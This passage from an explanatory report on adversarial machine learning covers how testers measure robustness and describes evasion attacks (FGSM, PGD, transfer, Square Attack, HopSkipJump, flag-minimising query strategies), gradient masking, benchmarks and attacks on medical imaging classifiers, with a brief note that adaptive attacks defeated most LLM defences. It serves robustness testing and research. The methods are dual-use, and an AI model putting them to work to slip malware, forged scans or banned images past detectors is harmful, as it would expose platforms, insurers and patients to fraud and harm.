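This experiment also shows how a distance budget can mislead. Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 added features on average, more than evading DREBIN did, so Sec-SVM looked more robust by that measure. But the apps altered to evade each classifier had similar overall statistics, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. An earlier Android study had allowed the attacker to change only 20 features. A tester using that limit would probably have rated Sec-SVM highly, though a real attacker would have had little reason to stop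 at 20.

The evidence that the altered apps were feasible is good but incomplete. The researchers installed and started the apps on an emulator, which shows that they were not obviously broken. They inferred that the malicious behaviour was intact because they had only added code, and that code never ran. They also argued that the apps would look plausible because the added code came from real apps, but they did not ask analysts to inspect the apps.

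Some benchmarks now test attacks in both feature space and problem space. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes ELSA-RAMD, an Android malware benchmark in which attacks alter lists of features in one track and the apps themselves in another.

### Measuring what survives

The *attack success rate* is the share of items that an attack gets past the classifier, but researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a filter detects 95% of malicious files, and an attack makes 40% of the detected ones evade it. The *robust detection rate*, meaning the detection rate that remains after the attack, is:

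95% × (1 − 0.40) = 57%

The filter originally caught 950 of 1,000 malicious files, and the attack gets 380 of those 950 through. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) counts only files that the model detected before the attack, so it would put the attack success rate at 40%. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by the whole dataset and also count the 50 files that the filter had already missed as successes, which makes the rate 43%.

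The robust detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a filter that flagged everything would be impossible to evade. Testers therefore use harmless items to set the threshold before the attack, then keep it fixed. *EXE-Bench* (2026), which ranks detectors of Windows malware, generally fixes the false positive rate at 1%. ELSA-RAMD requires entrants to keep theirs below 1%.

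Comparing attack success rates between models can give the wrong answer, even at the same false positive rate. Suppose a second filter detects only 60% of malicious files, and an attack gets 20% of those through. Its attack success rate is half that of the first filter, but under attack it catches only 48% of all malicious files, compared with 57% for the first. The second filter may have missed all the difficult files before the attack, leaving only those that are hardest to disguise. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* deals with this by attacking only files that every model in the comparison detects. That makes the attack equally hard for each model, but it ignores files that only the better models caught. An operator choosing a filter would do better to compare robust detection rates.

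When a tester has several attacks, the right measure is the worst case for each item, so a file counts as detected only if the classifier catches every version of it. Suppose the first filter faces two attacks. One gets 300 of the 950 detected files through, the other gets 250 through, and 100 files get through under both. If the tester counted only the more successful attack, 650 of the 1,000 files would still be detected. But an attacker who could try both would get 450 through, leaving 500 detected. Carlini and colleagues recommend the worst-case measure, although they say that in practice the strongest single attack often gives almost the same result. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) uses the worst-case measure to compare 37 detection systems under four threat models, all at a false positive rate of about 1%.

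A single robust detection rate also depends on how strong an attack the tester allowed. Plotting detection against attack strength shows whether a classifier fails gradually or all at once, and whether the ranking of two classifiers changes as attacks get stronger. Biggio and colleagues drew such curves to compare their eight spam filters. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, since a filter that blocks more legitimate mail than that would be of little use.

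Such a curve can also reveal a faulty test. Giving the attacker a bigger budget should never improve detection, so a rising curve means something is wrong with the attack. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack with no limit should always succeed, since it can at least replace the input with one from another class. That check works when the attacker's limit is a norm ball, but not when the input has to stay harmful. Malware that must still work might remain detectable however much its author adds to it, so a curve that levels off above zero does not necessarily indicate a mistake.

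### Why honest testers disagree

Pierazzi and colleagues' experiment supports two defensible robust detection rates for DREBIN, depending on how software failures are counted. Their software failed on about one app in ten because of bugs in a tool it relied on. They left those apps out when they reported that 100% had evaded, which makes the rate zero on the apps they could alter. If each software failure counts as a failed attack, DREBIN still caught about 560 of the 5,952 malicious apps, or 9.4%. With Sec-SVM and an attack designed to fool it by a wide margin, the software failed more often, and this second rate would be about 18%. The lower rates are a better guide to what an attacker with more reliable tools could do, while the higher rates better reflect what this software achieved.

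Testers can also disagree because they chose different threat models. One might let a spammer add 10 words with no access to the filter, while another might allow 50 words and full knowledge of the filter. Both results can be correct. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't refute the original claim, but can be valuable research because it may show that a defence is of little practical use.

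Even testers who agree on the threat model may get different results because of their software. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, giving each attack the same amount of computation. They scored each one by how close it came to the best result from any attack, across the whole range of perturbation budgets. One well-known attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on a standard set of small images when run from one software library and 26% when run from another. They say these gaps often come from small details, such as how many times the program restarts its search. A tester who used the weaker version would have made the same classifier look much more robust.

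If two testers used the same threat model, the lower robust detection rate is normally the better estimate, since any measured rate is an upper bound on the true one. Carlini and colleagues say if a defence reported 99% accuracy and someone later reduced that to 80%, researchers should quote 80% from then on, because "the original result is wrong".

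## How do testers search for inputs that evade a classifier?

Once a tester has written down the threat model, finding an evading input becomes an optimisation problem. Among all the inputs the attacker could submit, the tester wants the one that the classifier gets most badly wrong. "Badly" here means a high *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability and high when it gives it a low one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search as:

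max<sub>δ ∈ S</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its true class, θ the model's trained parameters and δ the change the attacker makes. *S* is the set of changes the threat model permits. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed inputs. For a malicious file, the loss rises as the file's score falls.

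Testers cannot try every permitted input. Even if each pixel in a 10,000-pixel picture could only keep its value or move one step up or down, there would be 3<sup>10,000</sup> versions to check. Testers therefore need a way to tell which changes are worth trying.

### Following the gradient

The *gradient* of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each feature, showing how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. A tester with white-box access to a neural network can compute the whole list with one run of backpropagation, a calculation engineers also use to train the network.

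Two groups published gradient-based attacks in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes one that evaded detectors of malicious PDFs. The detectors counted keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because that might corrupt the file. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear model.

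Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep image-recognition networks had the same weakness, and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and got one network to label a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (where pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Goodfellow, a co-author, regards this discovery and the earlier one as concurrent.

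The search used by Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

The tester computes the gradient of the loss at the original input and keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1. The tester then changes every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. An L∞ budget limits each pixel's change separately, so changing one pixel by less would not allow a larger change to another.

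A linear classifier shows why such small changes can work. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds the results to get a total *z*, called the *logit*. The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), converts the logit into the probability that an item is harmful. For one harmful item, the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Suppose also that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.02 and that ε is 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

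The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight. One pixel moves the logit by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 on average. But all 10,000 move it the same way, so the total shift is:

0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2

The logit falls from 1 to −1 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the item now passes.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the logit, because about half the pixels would push it up and the rest would push it down. If every weight had magnitude 0.02, randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.01 would typically shift the logit by about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift.

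For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst permitted input (ignoring limits on valid pixel values). Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when FGSM altered the images with an ε of 0.25. They argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because engineers design them to behave nearly linearly, which makes them easier to train.

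That part of the explanation is less well supported. Many deep networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and the argument assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that a network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM works on deep networks, so small changes evidently do add up in them, but the linear calculation cannot predict how much one step will change the output. The effect is also smaller for inputs with few features. On a loan form with 20 fields and the same weights, the shift would be 0.004, so an attacker would need to make large changes to a few answers.

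### Many small steps

If the loss curves, the direction that looked best at the starting point may be wrong a short distance away. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each:

*x*<sup>*t*+1</sup> = Π<sub>*x*+S</sub>(*x*<sup>*t*</sup> + α · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*(θ, *x*<sup>*t*</sup>, *y*)))

The tester usually starts at a random point in the permitted set and moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The symbol Π stands for *projection*, which returns an input that has left the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. With an ε of 0.15, a pixel that began at 0.40 must stay between 0.25 and 0.55, so if a step takes it to 0.56, projection puts it back at 0.55. After a set number of steps, the tester can start again from another random point and keep the worst result. (The name says "descent"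 because the method is usually written as lowering the negative of the loss.)

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran both methods on the same network for recognising handwritten digits in *Evasion Attacks*, a small teaching study. PGD took 20 steps with a step size (α) of 0.01.

| Budget (ε) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 98.63% | 97.67% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
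| Accuracy under PGD | 98.63% | 97.58% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

At the smallest budget, PGD's extra steps barely lowered accuracy, as one would expect if the loss were nearly linear over such a short distance. At a budget of 0.15, a tester who used only FGSM would have reported almost twice the accuracy measured under PGD.

*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes projection as enforcing the constraints that make an input valid, as well as the distance limit. Biggio and colleagues had done this with their PDFs by only allowing keyword counts to increase. Such constraints help keep inputs feasible, but a valid list of numbers may still not correspond to any working file.

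PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an input with a much higher loss exists elsewhere. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They could not rule out rare inputs with a far higher loss, and the conjecture does not cover attacks that work in some other way. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

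### Searching without gradients

Many screening classifiers have no useful gradient, even for a tester with a complete copy. The malware scanner described earlier adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees. Each tree checks conditions such as whether a file is larger than 1 megabyte. Adding a few bytes to a much smaller file leaves the score unchanged, but the score jumps when the file passes 1 megabyte. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Biggio and colleagues suggested that testers could attack trees with search heuristics instead.

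Real attackers often cannot see inside the model. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sorts attacks on malware detectors by whether the attacker has the model's gradients, only its scores, or only its yes-or-no answers. An attacker with none of these can still try a transfer attack.

In a **transfer attack**, the attacker trains a *substitute* model for the same task, uses FGSM or PGD to find inputs that fool it, and sends those inputs to the target. This can work because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar things. Goodfellow shows that two linear models trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s have similar weights, so a change that fools one should fool the other. Adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, including from models with gradients to decision trees.

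How well altered inputs transfer from one model to another varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues built altered digits against each of six models and tried them on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, although the changes were larger for some models than for others. An attacker who uses a substitute model can improve the odds by labelling its training data with the target's answers. Biggio and colleagues did this with only 100 PDFs, and their attack worked almost as well as one with full knowledge of the target. An attacker can also build inputs that fool several substitutes at once. In an experiment that Goodfellow cites, images built to fool four image-recognition models also fooled a fifth, which classified at most 6% of them correctly.

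Experiments with substitute models often give the attacker the same data as the defender, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. For *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues collected separate sets of pictures from Google and Bing for tasks such as telling bicycles from motorbikes. They ran 13,000 tests, varying the source of the pictures, the type of model and the proportion of each class. Attacks were substantially less effective when the substitute and the target differed in these respects. When an attack fails to transfer to the target, the reason may therefore be a poor substitute rather than a robust target.

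**Scores.** An attacker who can see the target's score can work by trial and error. *Square Attack*, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed for images, measures how far the correct class is ahead of its nearest rival:

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

The attack starts by adding narrow vertical stripes to the image, each of which raises or lowers the colours by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a square at random and shifts the colours inside it to either end of the permitted range. The attacker keeps each change that shrinks the margin and discards the rest. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops when the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

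This crude procedure needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the previous best attack of its kind on several ImageNet models, and it beat white-box attacks on some benchmarks. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because many image networks process neighbouring pixels together. For a PDF or a payment, where squares make no sense, a tester can use the same keep-or-discard rule with changes that suit the input.

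**Decisions.** Often the attacker learns only whether an item passed. *HopSkipJump*, introduced by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, can search with that alone. It works backwards, from an input that already fools the classifier towards the one the attacker wants to use:

1. Add noise to the original image until the classifier's answer changes. The result passes but looks terrible.
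2. Try the point halfway between this image and the original, then keep halving the gap that contains the change of answer. This locates the *decision boundary*, where the answer flips.
3. Make many small random changes at the boundary and record which of them pass.
4. Average the changes, counting those that pass as positive and those that fail as negative. The average points roughly away from the boundary, into the region that passes.
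5. Take a step in that direction, then return to step 2.

Each round usually brings the evading image closer to the original. If *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is a random change and *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is +1 when it passes and −1 when it fails, the average in step 4 is:

(1/*n*) Σ *z*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub>

The attack estimates the direction of the gradient using only yes-or-no answers, so it also works when the model has no gradient to compute. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes it as an improvement on the earlier Boundary Attack, which took random steps.

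### What a query costs

Researchers usually judge black-box attacks by the total number of queries. By that measure, attacks have improved rapidly. The original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that evade the classifier, and later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong thing to count. Someone who uploads an innocent picture to a social network pays almost nothing for the query. Someone whose picture gets flagged may lose the account. They propose:

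cost = *Q*<sub>total</sub> · *c*<sub>0</sub> + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> · *c*<sub>flagged</sub>

where *Q*<sub>total</sub> counts all queries, *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> counts those that the classifier flags, *c*<sub>0</sub> is the basic cost of a query and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the extra cost of a flag. They estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

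Existing attacks do badly by this standard. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several against an ImageNet model, counting a query as flagged when the model still gave the original label. HopSkipJump typically needed 1,752 queries to get within a set L2 distance of the original image, and 953 of them were flagged. A newer attack called RayS, tested with an L∞ budget of 8/255, needed only 328, but 244 of those were flagged.

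The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Repeatedly halving the range of floors takes few drops but breaks several eggs, while climbing one floor at a time takes many drops but breaks only one. Locating a decision boundary is the same problem, with flagged queries as the broken eggs. Repeatedly halving the interval between two images locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between them in about 10 queries, of which perhaps 5 get flagged. Moving in small steps from the image that passes could take 1,000 queries, but only the last gets flagged.

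Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt RayS on this principle and tried both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images. They allowed changes of up to 32/255, which were noticeable but did not alter what the pictures showed. The original needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Under the cost formula, the new version has the lower total once a flag is weighted about as heavily as one ordinary query. On a platform that restricted an account after seven violations, an attacker would need 12 accounts per picture instead of 25.

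That is still a lot of accounts for one picture. The savings were also harder to get with an L2 limit, where the cautious attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. The experiment carried no real penalties, because the company sold access to its detector and expected customers to submit such images. A platform might also notice a long series of nearly identical uploads, a risk the formula does not include.

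Being flagged has very different consequences for different attackers. A malware author who can scan files in private loses nothing, while a loan applicant who gets only one decision cannot run this kind of search at all. Testers should therefore report flagged queries separately from the total, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, so that operators can weight them for their own systems.

### When the search fails

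An attack that succeeds proves that an evading input exists. An attack that fails proves only that this search did not find one.

A common reason a search fails is *gradient masking*, Goodfellow's term for defences that deny the attacker a useful gradient without making the decision boundary any more secure. For example, when the logistic function turns a logit into a probability *p*, its slope is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is about 0.2 at a logit of 1 but about two billionths at a logit of 20, where the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds *p* to exactly 1 and the slope to zero.

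If an engineer multiplies every logit by 20, every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, because the logits keep their signs. The item in the linear example still evades the classifier after the same change to its pixels. But its logit before the attack is now 20, so the computed gradient of the probability is zero and FGSM changes no pixels. A careless tester would report that the classifier had become robust, but a tester can still evade it as easily as before by following the gradient of the logit instead.

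Biggio and colleagues had the same problem in their first experiments. Their neural networks seemed much more robust than the other PDF detectors, but the attack had stalled after a few steps on most files because the networks' scores were almost flat around those files. When they added a term to the search that drew each file towards typical harmless ones, many more files evaded detection.

Comparing attacks can reveal gradient masking. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, since it uses more knowledge of the model. If a black-box method such as a transfer attack or Square Attack succeeds more often than PGD, which is white-box, the gradient is probably misleading. Square Attack is useful here because it never computes a gradient.

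### Standard attacks and adaptive ones

Testers can reduce the chance of such mistakes by running several different attacks. *AutoAttack*, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four:

- Two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step size. They use different losses, and one of these is unaffected by rescaling the logits, which deals with the trick of multiplying them by 20.
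- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack.

The tester does not have to choose any settings, so there is less room to run the attacks badly. The result for each image is the worst case across the four attacks. The paper reports that one or more of the attacks fail dramatically on some classifiers, but at least one always works well.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its entries. The largest group is 98 models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. On average, these models classified 87.5% of unaltered images correctly and 53.4% under attack. The best got 93.6% and 75.3%. The 2017 model from Mądry and colleagues classified 46% correctly under PGD. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, 30 models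 averaged 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack with half the budget.

Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved, but even the best model misclassifies about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right when an attack changes pixel values by at most 8 steps out of 255. The scores also don't depend much on small details of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack, which posed little threat to the models it examined, and used a quarter of the images, yet its figures were only about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

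The leaderboard is much less informative about screening, because its main rankings cover photographs altered within a norm bound. Three of AutoAttack's four parts also need gradients, so only the fourth, Square Attack, would run on a malware scanner made of decision trees. Square Attack works by changing square patches of an image, and a list of file statistics has no such patches.

Developers can also tailor their defences to a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench acknowledges that new defences could become overfitted to AutoAttack, so it accepts results from *adaptive attacks*, which testers design with knowledge of the particular defence. It aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each model. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and, by definition, cannot be standardised.

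In their digit experiment, Hummel and colleagues tried a simple defence that rounded each pixel to one of 16 levels, and accuracy under PGD at an ε of 0.15 rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they had built the altered images against the undefended network, so the attack did not account for the rounding. Rounding also masks the gradient, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. An adaptive tester could compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, apply the rounding when checking each result, and search again. The 46.56% is therefore an upper bound on the defence's accuracy against an adaptive attack at that ε. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration.

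The same weakness appears in systems other than image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences it tested for large language models, although attacks had almost never succeeded against many of these defences in their developers' own tests.

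## How easily are medical screening classifiers fooled, and who would gain?

Medical scans are easy to attack in tests. A malicious file must still run after it is altered, but a scan has no such constraint, so testers can use PGD almost unchanged. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues did so for three kinds of diagnosis in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019, first posted in 2018).

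The researchers trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. They started each model from ResNet-50, a network already trained to recognise ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on public medical images. On unaltered images, the models did about as well as the published systems they were modelled on, although the melanoma model was somewhat weaker.

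One attack, PGD with 20 steps and an ε of 0.02, made changes too small to see. The other used an *adversarial patch*, a conspicuous sticker-like picture that an attacker designs once and can add to any image. For the black-box tests, the researchers designed each attack on a separately trained network with the same architecture. As a control, they pasted in patches from real images that the model had classified with high confidence.

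| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The white-box scores of zero are unsurprising, because PGD usually defeats undefended networks completely. The black-box results are closer to what a real attack would achieve, although the attacker in those tests is assumed to know the architecture. Finlayson and colleagues argue that an attacker could often guess it, since nearly all the most successful published systems adapted one of a few ImageNet networks.

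The patches from real images did much less damage, so the designed patches did more than cover part of the picture. On chest X-rays, though, the real-image patches had a larger effect than accuracy shows. Accuracy stayed at 92.1%, presumably because most of the test X-rays were healthy, while the ROC AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, barely better than guessing.

### The billing motive

In the United States, insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes for each diagnosis and treatment. *Upcoding* means billing for a more expensive category than the patient's condition or treatment justifies. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying, which would give providers a reason to fool the algorithm. The researchers mention a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary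 operations. If an insurer had required a classifier to approve each operation, such a doctor could have altered pictures of harmless moles until the model classified them as malignant.

There is good evidence that some providers already shape what they submit. The preprint cites a finding that some doctors billed the highest allowed amount more than 90% of the time. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up in *Science*, adds that some physicians exaggerate anaesthesia times. It also describes advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, that doctors not bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to reject that combination. Doctors could instead bill, using only true codes, for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

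Nobody knows how much money is at stake. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* gives estimates of fraud ranging from 3% to 10% of US health spending, or just over $100 billion to almost $400 billion in 2019. These totals include other kinds of fraud, such as kickbacks.

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US insurers, estimated that its members had paid an extra $942 million from 2023 to 2025 because hospitals recorded more patients as having complex conditions. About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). One example was anaemia after major bowel surgery. The association noted that the software hospitals use to help choose codes can often identify such diagnoses from a single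 laboratory value, and it found no matching change in the care patients received. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, a vice president of the association, said some of the coding might be correct but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely.

The insurers have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked necessary context. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that companies selling the tools blame the billing system itself. Hospitals complain that they are losing the AI billing contest (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). The analysis used insurance claims, which do not show whether patients really had anaemia. If most did, the hospitals were recording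 a condition they had previously overlooked.

Either way, this shows that hospitals now use software in work that affects what insurers pay, but not that anyone fooled a classifier. In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggested that billing teams might go further and automate the search for code combinations that maximise payment or avoid rejection. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care.

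Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the *Science* article mostly takes the insurer's point of view. An attack makes a correct decision wrong, whereas a *workaround* changes the input to correct a wrong decision. For example, a doctor might reword a record until an insurer's model approves a treatment it had wrongly refused. In the data, this workaround looks just like an attack, and often nobody can be certain which decision was correct. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues themselves imagine a similar case, in which a doctor is certain that a patient needs a strong opioid and adds phrases to the record to get the prescription past the insurer's risk model.

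Insurers also have a motive to tamper. The 2018 preprint describes how one could alter images of mild diabetic eye disease so that fewer patients qualified for surgery. Slee accepts that the *Science* article mentions competing interests but complains that its recommendations neglect attacks by insurers. One recommendation was to store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that investigators could detect later changes. Slee fears that this would also stop workarounds, but that seems overstated, since many workarounds involve codes and notes, which the fingerprint does not cover. The fingerprint would also expose an insurer that altered an image.

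### Forged mammograms

PGD leaves a scan looking the same, so a radiologist who checks it can see that the classifier is wrong. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested an attack meant to deceive both the classifier and the radiologist. They trained a cancer classifier on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre. They also trained two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. One GAN added cancerous-looking tissue to images of healthy breasts, and the other removed cancers from images.

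Before the attack, the classifier was right about 44 of the 74 cancer images in the test set and 319 of the 364 healthy ones. The forgeries reversed its answer on 42 of those 44 and 209 of those 319, for a total of 251 of 363, or 69.1%. The separate results for cancer and healthy images matter more to a hospital than the total. The cancer detection rate fell from 59.5% to 2.7%, assuming the attacker left alone the 30 cancers the classifier had already missed. The total reversal rate is lower than the rate for cancer images because healthy images were far more numerous and harder to reverse.

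A more robust classifier would not necessarily have done better. If a generator removes the tumour from an image, "no cancer" may be the right answer for that image, though wrong for the patient. The classifier separated forged cancers from forged healthy images (ROC AUC 0.94) better than it separated real cancers from real healthy images (0.82).

Five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging then judged which of 436 images were real. Half were forged. The radiologists did not have to make a diagnosis. Next they studied 100 real images beside their forged versions, then judged 440 new images.

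| Experience | Forgeries spotted, before training | After | Real images recognised, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years' experience. The radiologist with 13 years' experience spotted more forgeries afterwards but recognised fewer than half of the real images, which suggests that this radiologist had become more suspicious rather than more skilled. Years of experience did not predict who would do well.

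Even the best reader, a radiologist, could not have screened for forgeries unaided. This reader initially spotted 71% of the forgeries and mistook about 6% of real images for fakes. If one image in 1,000 were forged, about 99% of the images this reader called fake would be real. Radiologists at work might do better, because they have earlier scans, clinical notes and full-resolution images, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reduced the resolution. Radiologists at work might also do worse, because nobody would have asked them to look for forgeries.

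### Are medical models unusually fragile?

*Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracies of 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on brain MRI after changes of at most 0.004 to each pixel. These are some of the most striking figures in this field, and a review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), still repeats them.

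The study used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. For each kind of image, Joel and colleagues took VGG16, another network already trained on other images, and trained it further to tell cancer from non-cancer, using two thirds of the images for training and the rest for testing. They attacked the models using white-box PGD with ten steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the study's description of the attack indicates, a change of 0.004 is about one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

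| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.41% | 76.43% | 93.64% |
| Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.004 | 25.64% | 23.93% | 6.36% |
| 100% minus the unaltered accuracy | 24.59% | 23.57% | 6.36% |

The last two rows nearly match, as happens when an attack reverses almost every answer, so that wrong answers become right. The software apparently pushed each image away from the model's own answer rather than away from the true diagnosis. An attacker who knew the diagnoses would have left the model's mistakes alone, and accuracy would have been close to zero for all three models. The MRI model's 6.4% therefore reflects that it made the fewest mistakes before the attack, not that it is the most fragile. With a budget of 0.001, all three models lost between 31 and 34 percentage points of accuracy.

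Joel and colleagues ran the same attack on models that classify non-medical images. With a budget of 0.004, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.1% to 71.9%, and accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed. They concluded that medical models are more vulnerable. Researchers have suggested several possible reasons.

One possible explanation is that medical images are highly standardised, so a small change might move an image far from anything the network has learned. The handwritten digits count against this, because they are also standardised, each centred on a plain background, yet their model was the hardest to fool of the five. Standardisation does help an attacker in another way, as Finlayson and colleagues point out. Hospitals control positioning and exposure, so an altered image, unlike an altered road sign, does not have to keep working from different angles and in different light.

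All five models in this study started from a pretrained VGG16, so shared pretraining cannot explain the difference. It may make black-box attacks easier, because an attacker can start from the same public network as the developer. The 2018 black-box tests are consistent with this, but they did not include substitute models with other architectures or different pretraining, so they do not show how much shared pretraining helps an attacker.

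Small datasets may explain why medical classifiers are easily fooled, and these results don't rule that out. CIFAR-10, with 60,000 pictures, and the digit collection, with 70,000, are 15 to 41 times as large as the medical collections. However, networks trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs also fail under attack, so more data alone would not make a medical model safe.

Image size could explain much of the difference. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Medical images are usually much larger, and many tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the score, as they did in the linear example with 10,000 pixels. A fair comparison would use the same image size and the same number of training images.

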